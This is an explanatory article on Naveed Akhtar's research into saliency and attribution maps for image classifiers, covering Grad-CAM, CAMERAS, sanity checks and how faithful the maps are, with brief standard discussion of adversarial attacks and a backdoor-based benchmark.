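# Naveed Akhtar's research on saliency maps and attribution for visual classifiers

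## What saliency maps are meant to show, and where Akhtar's work fits

Naveed Akhtar is a computer vision researcher at the University of Melbourne who develops and tests ways of explaining image classifiers, the programs that assign a label such as "ostrich" or "volleyball" to a picture. The usual explanation is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's output. The map, laid over the photograph as a heat map, should let a person check whether the label "ostrich" came from the bird or from the grass behind it. In his papers, most written with colleagues at the University of Western Australia (UWA), Akhtar tries to make these maps sharper and to establish whether they reflect the classifier at all.

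An experiment with images of doctors and nurses shows what people hope to learn from saliency maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell the two professions apart, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training images were skewed, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement confirmed what the maps had suggested, but most uses of saliency maps don't include such a check.

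### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, and gives every possible label a score. It chooses the label with the highest score. Akhtar's main experiments use convolutional neural networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a grid of values called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters near the input respond to edges and patches of colour, whatever the object, while those near the output respond to object parts. The last layers combine their values into class scores. Training sets the filters by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the scores fit the labels of the training images, so reading the program does not explain its decisions.

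Most methods use the gradient to measure how a pixel affects a score. The partial derivative of the "dog" score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets very slightly brighter and everything else stays the same. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives over all pixels, and backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it in one backward pass through the network. In the simplest case, given in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the gradient of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, the weights the function gives its two inputs. That gradient is the same for every input, whereas a deep network's gradient differs from image to image. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has already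 levelled off.

*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) defines the general task formally. For a fixed model $M$ and an image $I$, a saliency method computes $S(M, I) = W$, where $W$ holds one weight per pixel. The weights may be zeros and ones, so that $W$ masks out the irrelevant pixels, or real numbers that grade each pixel's relevance. Some researchers call $W$ an "attribution map", especially when the method follows gradients back to the input; Akhtar treats "saliency map" and "attribution map" as synonyms. Much of the later argument depends on the map being specific to $M$, because a map that would be the same for a different model cannot explain this one.

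### Covering up the image, or reading the network

Hiding a region is the most direct way to find out whether it matters. Occlusion methods mask one patch at a time, rerun the classifier and record how far the score falls. They don't need access to the network's internals. But regions can matter in combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so practical perturbation methods test only some of them or add assumptions, such as that the important area is smooth. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) object in *CAMERAS* that maps made with such assumptions partly reflect the assumptions and not only the model.

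Other methods use the network's activation maps from the forward pass and its gradients from the backward pass. This typically takes about a tenth of the computation that occlusion needs. The best known is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Akhtar's group built on directly. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to object parts and the grid still preserves where those parts occur in the image.

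Let that layer have activation maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each with $m \times n$ positions, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first computes the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every value in every map, and averages these derivatives within each map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad Z = m \times n$$

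The single number $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how strongly filter $k$ pushes the score up or down. Next comes a weighted sum of the maps, with negative totals set to zero (the function that does this is called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values, which probably belong to other classes, and found that the maps located objects less well without this step. The resulting map is only as large as the activation maps, 14 × 14 in the widely used VGG-16 network, so the last step enlarges it to the size of the image. It does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.

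Grad-CAM loses detail when it averages the derivatives. If the four derivatives over a 2 × 2 map are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the averaged weight is 1, and Grad-CAM applies that weight at all four positions although only one of them affects the score. Enlarging the map to the size of the image loses even more detail. In the ResNet network, the last activation maps measure 7 × 7 and the image 224 × 224, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the final values, as Jalwana and colleagues point out. Their method, CAMERAS, aims to reduce both losses.

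### Why a convincing map can be wrong

A map's sharpness is separate from its faithfulness, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as how accurately it explains the function the model has learned. They distinguish faithfulness from interpretability, which is how easily people can make sense of the map, and expect some trade-off between the two. To measure faithfulness, they compared several kinds of map with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older method that follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two maps together to get finer detail, scored highest at 0.261. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so even the highest score shows only loose agreement. Occlusion maps are also only a stand-in for the truth, because no dataset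 records which pixels a trained network actually used.

Without such a record, people tend to judge a map by whether it falls on the object. This can favor unfaithful maps, because a method that outlines whatever stands out in the photograph will nearly always produce a sensible-looking map, while a faithful map of a faulty classifier will look odd.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with watermarks. In a well-known success story of the field, a saliency method highlighted a photographer's watermark for a classifier of horses and cars, and the researchers concluded that the method had revealed the classifier's reliance on that mark. Clark and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the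 cat images, so it usually indicated a dog. In the second, it appeared on half of all images regardless of the animal, and in the third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.92 on images of the same kind but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

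The maps did not distinguish the three groups of networks. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tried gave the watermark high importance however the network had been trained, and the results resembled those of an edge-detection filter, which uses no network. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training accounted for at most 3%. The maps for networks trained without watermarks are not clearly wrong, since those networks lost some accuracy on watermarked images and the watermark must have affected their scores. But a user looking for the shortcut could not have told from the maps which networks had learned it. Grad-CAM and CAMERAS were not among the five methods, so the finding may not apply to them.

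### Randomising the network

The suspicion that some maps are little more than edge detection goes back to the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which gave the field its standard sanity checks. Their main idea is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. In cascading randomisation, they replace the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compute a new map after each step. By the end the network is useless as a classifier, and a map that still looks the same cannot depend on what the network learned in training. The process took 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They also ran the check on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

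The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM had done best in the comparison with occlusion two years earlier, so the two ways of measuring faithfulness give conflicting results.

For Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, the result depends on how the maps are compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The method multiplies a gradient term by the input, so the input image can remain visible even when the gradient is noise. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure, structural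 similarity, its maps for Inception v3 clustered at the top with those of the two methods that failed.

A second check randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and a person who saw only that map could easily have accepted it.

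Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolutional layer to explain why a map of an untrained network would show edges. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's responses in the surrounding 3 × 3 block are positive. That pattern is the same everywhere across an even patch of sky, so the gradient is too. At the boundary of an object, the pattern changes and a line appears, whatever values the filter holds. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

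A saliency map can pass the check by changing with the weights and still mark the wrong regions as important. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Researchers sometimes infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it, but it isn't quite conclusive, because the outcome depends on the images and the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). With pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed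 visibly from those of a random network.

Jalwana and colleagues inferred from the 2018 results that methods tend to pass if they keep outside influences, such as priors and thresholds, out of the map. This rule guided the design of CAMERAS.

### From attacks to explanations

Akhtar took a master's degree at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg in Germany and a doctorate in computer vision at the University of Western Australia (UWA), then held research fellowships at UWA and the Australian National University. Akhtar was also a senior lecturer at UWA, and now holds a senior research fellowship at Melbourne under an Australian Research Council award for early-career researchers. The award is worth AU$437,254 and supports work on "glass-box" machine vision.

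Akhtar's closest collaborators come from UWA. He and two professors there, Ajmal Mian and Mohammed Bennamoun, supervised the doctoral work of Mohammad Jalwana, the first author of CAMERAS. Peiyu Yang, also at UWA, led several of the later papers.

The group's work on explanation grew out of its work on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong label. Akhtar and Mian published a survey of such attacks in 2018. Attacks and saliency methods rely on nearly the same information, namely which pixel changes move the score most, and both usually get it from the gradient. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) uses this overlap. It computes a single perturbation over many images, always pushing towards the same target label, and recognisable features of the target class emerge in what normally looks like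 noise. The article extends a 2020 conference paper by the same four people. Australia's Office of National Intelligence funded a project on explaining networks in adversarial settings, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded two on attacks.

CAMERAS appeared in 2021, and two papers followed at the AAAI conference in 2023. *Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposed maps that describe a class without starting from a particular image, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) dealt with path attribution, the family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients. Two more papers on path attribution came out that year, *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023), as did Akhtar's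 survey. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presented BackX, a benchmark that plants a known behaviour in a network so that the right answer is available for comparison. Akhtar had moved to Melbourne by then, and the paper lists the other three authors at UWA.

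## How CAMERAS makes sharper maps, and whether they stay faithful

CAMERAS, short for "Enhanced Resolution And Sanity preserving Class Activation Mapping", is designed to recover the detail that Grad-CAM loses when it averages the gradients and enlarges the map. Jalwana and colleagues explain why both problems are hard to fix. Grad-CAM's averaging suppresses noise, and using a separate gradient for every position would bring that noise back, because a small change in activation can greatly exaggerate a gradient. Earlier layers have larger grids, so their maps need less enlarging, but their filters respond in much the same way whatever the class. Combining several layers requires a rule for choosing them.

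CAMERAS keeps using the last convolutional layer but runs the network on several enlarged copies of the image. Larger copies produce larger grids. Averaging over the copies, instead of over the positions in a grid, reduces the noise and keeps the differences between positions.

### From enlarged copies to one map

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Classify the original image and note the label.
2. Enlarge the image in stages by bilinear interpolation and classify each copy. Discard any copy that gets a different label.
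3. For each remaining copy, record the last layer's activation maps and the derivative of the label's score with respect to every value in them. Resize both to the dimensions of the original image.
4. Average the resized activation maps over the copies, and average the resized gradients separately.
5. Multiply the two averages point by point for each filter, add the results over all filters, set negative totals to zero and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

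With $A_k^*$ for the averaged activations of filter $k$ and $W_k^*$ for its averaged gradients, the map is

$$\Psi = f\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k W_k^* \odot A_k^*\Big)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ is point-by-point multiplication and $f$ is the final rescaling. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 map with derivatives 4, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the activation is 3 everywhere. Grad-CAM's weight of 1 gives a score of 3 at all four positions. Point-by-point multiplication gives 12 at the one position that affects the output and 0 at the others.

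A ResNet shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so the original 224-pixel image gives a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A 448-pixel copy gives a 14 × 14 grid, and each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of the original. At about 1,000 pixels, the grid is roughly 32 × 32 and each cell covers about 7 × 7 original pixels, which is fine enough to follow the outline of a volleyball. Even this largest grid has only 1,024 values for the original's 50,176 pixels, so interpolation still fills in about 98% of them, compared with 99.9% for Grad-CAM.

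Jalwana and colleagues set the maximum size to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, where improvement generally levels off, and the number of steps to seven. Followed literally, the step rule in their pseudocode would pass 1,000 pixels at the fourth copy, so they probably intended equal steps. The number of steps makes a modest difference. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, they found that maps made with five to ten steps differed from each other by 7% to 15% of their average size.

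The extra passes make CAMERAS about six times slower than Grad-CAM. With ResNet on the same graphics card, CAMERAS took 0.44 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.07. Perturbation methods took far longer. RISE, which scores the image under thousands of random masks, took 26.4 seconds, and extremal perturbation, which searches for the mask of a given area that best preserves the score, took 35.8.

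### The pointing game

The main published evidence for CAMERAS comes from a test called the pointing game. For each labelled object class in an image, the method produces a map, which scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of that class. The final score is the average accuracy over classes. Jalwana and colleagues used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, two collections of everyday scenes with marked objects. They also report scores for a "difficult" subset with small objects and distracting ones.

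Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, *SESS*, and used the same test. SESS also enlarges the image, but it cuts each copy into 224-pixel squares because networks work best at the input size they were trained on. It makes an ordinary saliency map for each square, weights the map by the square's class score and merges the results. SESS can be added to any saliency method. Its paper reports scores for plain Grad-CAM identical to those in the CAMERAS paper, so the two sets of results appear comparable.

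The table gives percentage accuracy for all images, then for the difficult subset. "Image centre" is a baseline that always points at the middle of the image. NormGrad is a gradient method from 2020. cMWP passes a fixed total of relevance back through the network and contrasts the chosen class with the others.

| Method | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | VOC, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
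| Image centre | 27.8 / 19.5 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
| Gradient | 35.0 / 29.4 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 76.3 / 56.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 42.1 / 35.3 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 75.9 / 53.0 |
| NormGrad | – | – | 84.6 / 72.2 | 81.9 / 64.8 |
| cMWP | 58.5 / 53.6 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 79.9 / 66.5 |
| RISE | 54.7 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 86.9 / 75.1 |
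| Extremal perturbation | 56.5 / 51.5 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 88.0 / 76.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.3 / 52.3 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| CAMERAS | 69.9 / 66.4 | 55.4 / 50.7 | 94.2 / 88.8 | 86.2 / 76.2 |
| Grad-CAM with SESS | 67.0 / 63.2 | 62.0 / 57.8 | 93.0 / 86.1 | 90.4 / 80.8 |

CAMERAS makes its largest gain on COCO with ResNet-50, where it reaches 69.9%, compared with 58.5% for the next best method in the original comparison. The share of misses falls from 41.5% to 30.1%, which is the "27.5% error reduction" in the paper's summary. Calculated the same way, the reduction on VOC with ResNet-50 is larger, at about 38%. With VGG-16, CAMERAS gains only 1.2 points over Grad-CAM on COCO, and it trails Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbation on the full VOC set. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to ResNet being the better classifier, but Grad-CAM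 with SESS does well on both and clearly beats CAMERAS on VGG-16.

Much of the improvement in CAMERAS may come from processing the image at several sizes rather than from keeping the gradients separate. SESS keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per map and changes only the scales and the crops, yet it raises Grad-CAM from 57.3% to 67.0% on COCO with ResNet-50, most of the way to CAMERAS's score, though this isn't a controlled comparison.

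A high score in the pointing game doesn't necessarily mean that a map is faithful. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) cautions that a saliency method's score is limited by the classifier it explains, and that the score should not be the main criterion. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will peak on the water and count as a miss. The score also depends only on the map's highest point. *The Weighting Game* (2022) instead measures how much of the map's total weight lies on the object, and gives an example in which a map with a perfect pointing score has only 19.2% of its weight there.

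### Two scores that reward compact maps

Jalwana and colleagues make the same complaint about the pointing game and propose two metrics that use the whole map. For positive map density, they multiply the image by the map, so that unimportant pixels go dark, and read off the probability the classifier still gives the correct label. They divide this probability by the map's average value:

$$\rho^+ = \frac{P(I \odot \Psi)}{\text{mean}(\Psi)}, \qquad \rho^- = \frac{P(I \odot (1-\Psi))}{\text{mean}(1-\Psi)}$$

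Negative map density, $\rho^-$, does the same with the map inverted, which darkens the important pixels. A good map should have a high $\rho^+$ and a low $\rho^-$.

Suppose one map marks a quarter of the pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 when given only that quarter. Then $\rho^+$ is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. A second map marks half the pixels and preserves a probability of 0.9, so it scores 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The first map scores higher because it is smaller, although it preserves less of the classifier's confidence. A map that marks one pixel in a hundred and preserves a probability of only 0.05 would score even higher, at 5, which is well above anything in the published results. The negative score partly offsets this bias, because when a map leaves out important pixels, the probability stays high after the map is inverted.

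On the ImageNet validation images, CAMERAS scored 3.20 for ResNet on the positive metric, against 2.33 for Grad-CAM and 1.67 for NormGrad, with similar gaps for DenseNet and Inception. The differences on the negative metric were smaller. The ResNet scores, in the same order, were 0.81, 0.86 and 0.96, and for Inception CAMERAS barely beat NormGrad, at 0.93 against 0.95. Jalwana and colleagues also blended a CAMERAS map gradually into the broader Grad-CAM map of the same image. The positive score fell steadily while the pointing-game score didn't change. This confirms that the positive metric gives lower scores to spread-out maps, but such a map may be right if the classifier uses a large area of the image.

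The paper gives no insertion or deletion scores, the more established measures of how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in the map's order. SESS, a multi-scale procedure by Tursun and colleagues, offers an indirect hint of what they might show. On 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, it raised Grad-CAM's combined insertion and deletion score only from 56.0 to 57.3, far less than the ten-point gain in the pointing game. Part of the difference may arise because objects usually fill most of an ImageNet photograph, which leaves less room to improve than on COCO. Even so, the result suggests that better localisation may bring only a little more faithfulness.

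### Does the extra detail come from the model?

The case for faithfulness is that CAMERAS uses no smoothness prior or threshold and requires no change to the network, so outside influence could enter only through interpolation. Jalwana and colleagues conjecture that the maps will always pass sanity checks as long as the interpolation is a simple first-order function of signals from the model, which is why they chose bilinear interpolation.

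They don't prove the conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds generally. Guided Backpropagation takes its values from the network and still fails the randomisation check, so a map can come entirely from the model's signals and reveal little about what the model has learned. CAMERAS also interpolates the photograph itself, so the network processes images larger and smoother than those it was trained on. Requiring the label to stay the same guards against the worst effects, but a network can reach the same label for different reasons at different sizes.

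The direct evidence is a figure showing cascading randomisation on a ResNet. The CAMERAS map loses its structure as soon as the last layer is randomised, as it should. However, the figure covers only one type of network, and readers have to compare the maps by eye. In the 2018 study that introduced the check, the result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity, so numerical scores would have made this evidence much stronger.

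A method can also pass the 2018 checks and still mislead, as Grad-CAM does. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16, but fixed at zero the weights connecting the lowest nine of the last grid's 14 rows to the classifier. As a result, a strip 54 pixels high at the bottom of the image, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The correct label was still among the network's five best guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet images. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the strip even though the network could not use it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including the half that cannot affect that network's output.

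Taimeskhanov and colleagues find fault with using a single weight for each activation map, which is the first problem CAMERAS sets out to fix. A position with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero in every enlarged copy of the image, so CAMERAS should give it no importance, apart from some blurring at the border. They did not analyse CAMERAS, but their result is the best independent support for its point-by-point weighting.

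The case for the enlarged copies is weaker. Jalwana and colleagues argue in two lemmas that bilinear interpolation is more accurate when the starting grid is closer in size to the target, and that a larger grid therefore gives no more error than a smaller one. It follows that the average error over a set of grids cannot exceed the error of the worst grid. They conclude that CAMERAS will be at least as accurate as the same procedure on the original image alone, and will improve steadily as larger copies are added.

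The first lemma describes a tendency and has exceptions. If a signal rises in a straight line to a peak at its midpoint and falls the same way, three evenly spaced samples reproduce it exactly, while four miss the peak. More importantly, both lemmas assume that all the grids sample the same underlying map. A 14 × 14 grid from a 448-pixel copy samples a different map from the 7 × 7 grid, because every object is now twice as large relative to the filters. A filter that responded to a whole dog's head may now cover only an ear. The larger grid may well be useful, but the mathematics of interpolation can't establish that.

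CAMERAS's agreement with other methods is some evidence that its maps are faithful. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", earlier researchers had used perturbation methods to show that the Inception network associated the label with the spoon instead of the sauce. CAMERAS also marked the spoon, without the adjustments to individual images that the perturbation methods needed. This is only one example, but it is more informative than a map that marks the expected object, because nobody marking the image by hand would have chosen the spoon.

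### Attacking an image and repairing it

Because attacks and explanations both look for influential pixels, Jalwana and colleagues also used CAMERAS to improve an attack. They started from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the pixels in many small steps along the gradient. Their version looks for a perturbation $p$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{J}(I_p, \ell_{ll}) + \beta\,\lVert p \odot (1 - \Psi)\rVert_2 .$$

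The first term pushes the altered image $I_p$ towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The second penalises changes to pixels with low importance in the CAMERAS map $\Psi$, with $\beta$ set to 50. Changes are not penalised where the map equals 1. On the ImageNet validation images, this made the perturbation 56.5% smaller on average than with ordinary PGD, while ResNet-50's confidence in the wrong label stayed at 99.99%. This shows that the marked regions are sufficient for an attack. But ordinary PGD has no such penalty, so part of the reduction may come from the penalty and not from the quality of the map.

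Jalwana and colleagues also use the attack in a new sanity check, described in the supplement. They attack an image, then restore its original pixels one by one, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the classifier's confidence in the correct label should recover almost at once. The score is the relative shortfall from an ideal curve that recovers immediately, so lower is better. If the ideal confidence is 0.9 and the average during the repair is 0.72, the score is (0.9 − 0.72)/0.9 = 0.2. The check is in effect an insertion test that starts from an attacked image instead of a blurred or blank one.

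CAMERAS scored better than Grad-CAM on the example images, but the test is circular. Jalwana and colleagues corrupted the images with their enhanced version of PGD, which uses the CAMERAS map to decide where to concentrate changes. The damage therefore gathers in the pixels that CAMERAS ranks highest, and repairing pixels in that order removes it quickly. Repairs in Grad-CAM's order reach those pixels later, because its map played no part in placing the damage. Even an arbitrary map could score well if it guided the attack and marked an area large enough for the attack to succeed. The comparison would be fairer with ordinary PGD, or with a separate attack guided by each method's own map. The supplement also gives scores only for individual images, with no average over a dataset.

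### Little independent testing

Independent tests of CAMERAS and accounts of its use in applied work are hard to find, so most of the available scores come from the people who built it. Researchers who have since developed sharper maps have mostly compared them with other methods. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2024), in *Poly-cam*, also aim for sharper maps, but they use earlier layers, which CAMERAS avoids. They refine the coarse map from the last layer with activation maps from progressively earlier ones, and they don't use gradients, which they consider a source of noise. Their 14 comparison methods include Grad-CAM, RISE and two other high-resolution methods, but not CAMERAS. The 57 papers reviewed by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, don't include it either, although their search covered the conference where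 it was published.

In their review, Eshghi and colleagues are cautiously positive about high-resolution maps in general. They point to insertion and deletion results for VGG-16 in which methods such as Poly-CAM combine fine detail with good scores, so a map can be both sharp and faithful. They also warn that if a classifier relies on misleading evidence, higher resolution may only show that evidence more clearly.

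The metrics for faithfulness are still in doubt. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) compared existing metrics for class activation maps on a synthetic dataset in which the correct attributions are known. They also proposed a composite score that identifies faithful maps more reliably.

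## Maps of a class that do not start from one image

The CAMERAS map for "chocolate sauce" marked the spoon in one photograph. It couldn't show whether the network associates spoons with that label in general, because such a map covers only a single image. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana study what visual pattern a classifier associates with a class in general. Their method, which they call input-agnostic saliency mapping, produces a picture instead of a heat map. The picture is the same size as the classifier's input and should display the features that the network links to a label such as "castle". Since a class can look many ways, repeated runs give somewhat different pictures, and Akhtar and Jalwana accept all of them as valid.

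### The panda and the queen

Akhtar and Jalwana also argue that maps of single images have a built-in flaw. In Proposition 1, they claim that a saliency method depends only weakly on the classifier, so it may produce the map of a "canonical classifier" instead of the real one. A canonical classifier is an ideal classifier that gives the known label a probability close to 1.

Akhtar and his colleagues ask the reader to imagine a photograph of a panda on a chair and another of a queen on a throne. The contents are so different that the classifier must process the images differently. But if the silhouettes are alike, a saliency method may produce nearly the same map for both, so the map reflects little of what the classifier did. Existing methods also take the label as given. A perfect map for "panda" would mark the pixels that raise the panda score most, so a method that aims for such a map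 may describe a classifier that is certain of the panda, even if the real one is not.

This argument is not a proof, because the proposition calls methods "susceptible" to the error without defining the word mathematically, and Akhtar and Jalwana don't show such a pair of maps from an actual network. The example also has a harmless explanation. A saliency map records where the evidence is, not what it looks like, so a classifier that recognises both subjects by their bodies should get two similar maps. To test whether a map depends on the classifier, researchers need to keep the image and change the classifier, as in the 2018 randomisation check, which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Fixing the label doesn't replace the classifier either, because Grad-CAM takes its derivatives from the real network, however unsure that network is. The new method also fixes a label in advance and maximises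 its probability, so the objection to fixing the label would apply to it too.

Akhtar and Jalwana conclude that highly refined maps can misrepresent a model, which they think explains why methods that aim for precision fail sanity checks more often. Their conclusion would apply to CAMERAS, but it does not identify which sharp maps are wrong. For example, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both score individual pixels, but only Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation check. The conclusion is therefore a reason to test CAMERAS more thoroughly, not evidence against it.

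Akhtar and Jalwana consider weak dependence on the classifier a defect. They took the idea of weak dependence partly from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), where weak dependence on the input is a virtue, so the term can cause confusion.

### Building the picture

The method looks for one pattern that pushes any photograph towards the chosen class when subtracted from it. The pattern starts as a black image, and each round has five steps:

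1. Draw 128 images at random, subtract the current pattern from each and clip the results to the valid range of pixel values.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss, an error measure that falls as the chosen label becomes more probable. Average the gradients over the batch.
3. Combine this average with those of earlier rounds to get a smoother step.
4. Try the step in both directions and keep the one that gives the chosen label the higher average probability.
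5. If the pattern has grown too large, shrink it.

Averaging favours features that work on many photographs over those that work on only one. The last step uses the rule

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nu \rVert_2}\Big), \qquad \eta = 30,$$

where $\nu$ is the pattern and $\lVert \nu \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If that size reaches 60, the rule halves every value. Without a limit, the algorithm could succeed by pushing a few influential pixels to extremes. With it, many pixels have to contribute together, and Akhtar and Jalwana find that recognisable shapes then emerge.

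After 650 rounds, the method cleans the pattern. It feeds the pattern to the network, enlarges the activations to image size and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It then runs another 150 rounds, keeping the loss low while penalising the pattern wherever these activations are weak. The penalty closely resembles the one that concentrated the CAMERAS attack on important pixels, and it has the same weight, 50. The whole cycle runs twice. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, one picture takes about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and 14 for ResNet-50. At that rate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days for VGG-16.

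The size limit, the penalty and the choice of what to remove as noise all help shape the picture. Akhtar and Jalwana stress that the whole signal comes from the model and that interpolation, the only outside operation, just helps to remove noise. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), however, warns that hand-designed constraints in related methods "may introduce external biases".

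The photographs are another outside influence. Akhtar and Jalwana criticise earlier researchers for explaining models with features taken from a dataset, which ties the explanation to that dataset. Their own method can depict a castle without labelled examples of towers or battlements, but every gradient depends on images drawn from the distribution on which the model was trained. The method therefore still relies on a dataset, though not on any single image.

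### A score that is nearly built in

To evaluate the pictures, Akhtar and Jalwana chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures of each, first for VGG-16 and then for ResNet-50. They then tested whether a classifier could sort the pictures into the right classes. Their "model score" adapts the Inception score, a standard measure for image generators:

$$M(t \mid s) = \frac{1}{L}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{cond}} \,\|\, P_{\text{marg}})\big]\Big)$$

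Here $s$ is the source classifier, which guided how the pictures were made, $t$ is the target classifier that sorts them, and $L$ is the number of classes. The KL divergence measures how much the prediction for one picture differs from the overall prediction for all of them. With ten classes, if the target confidently gives each class its own label, the divergence is $\ln 10$ and the score is 10/10 = 1. If it gives every picture the same prediction, the divergence is zero and the score is 1/10 = 0.1.

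| Source of the pictures | Sorted by VGG-16 | Sorted by ResNet-50 | Sorted by DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Akhtar and Jalwana take the two scores of 0.99 as confirmation that the pictures reflect the source model with high fidelity. However, the algorithm adjusts each pattern over hundreds of rounds until the source classifier predicts the chosen label, and the score is then based on the same classifier's predictions. This doesn't quite guarantee a high score, because the algorithm optimises photographs with the pattern subtracted, while the score uses the pattern alone. Still, a pattern that looked like noise to people could also score close to 1. The classifiers also had only ten possible labels instead of the usual thousand.

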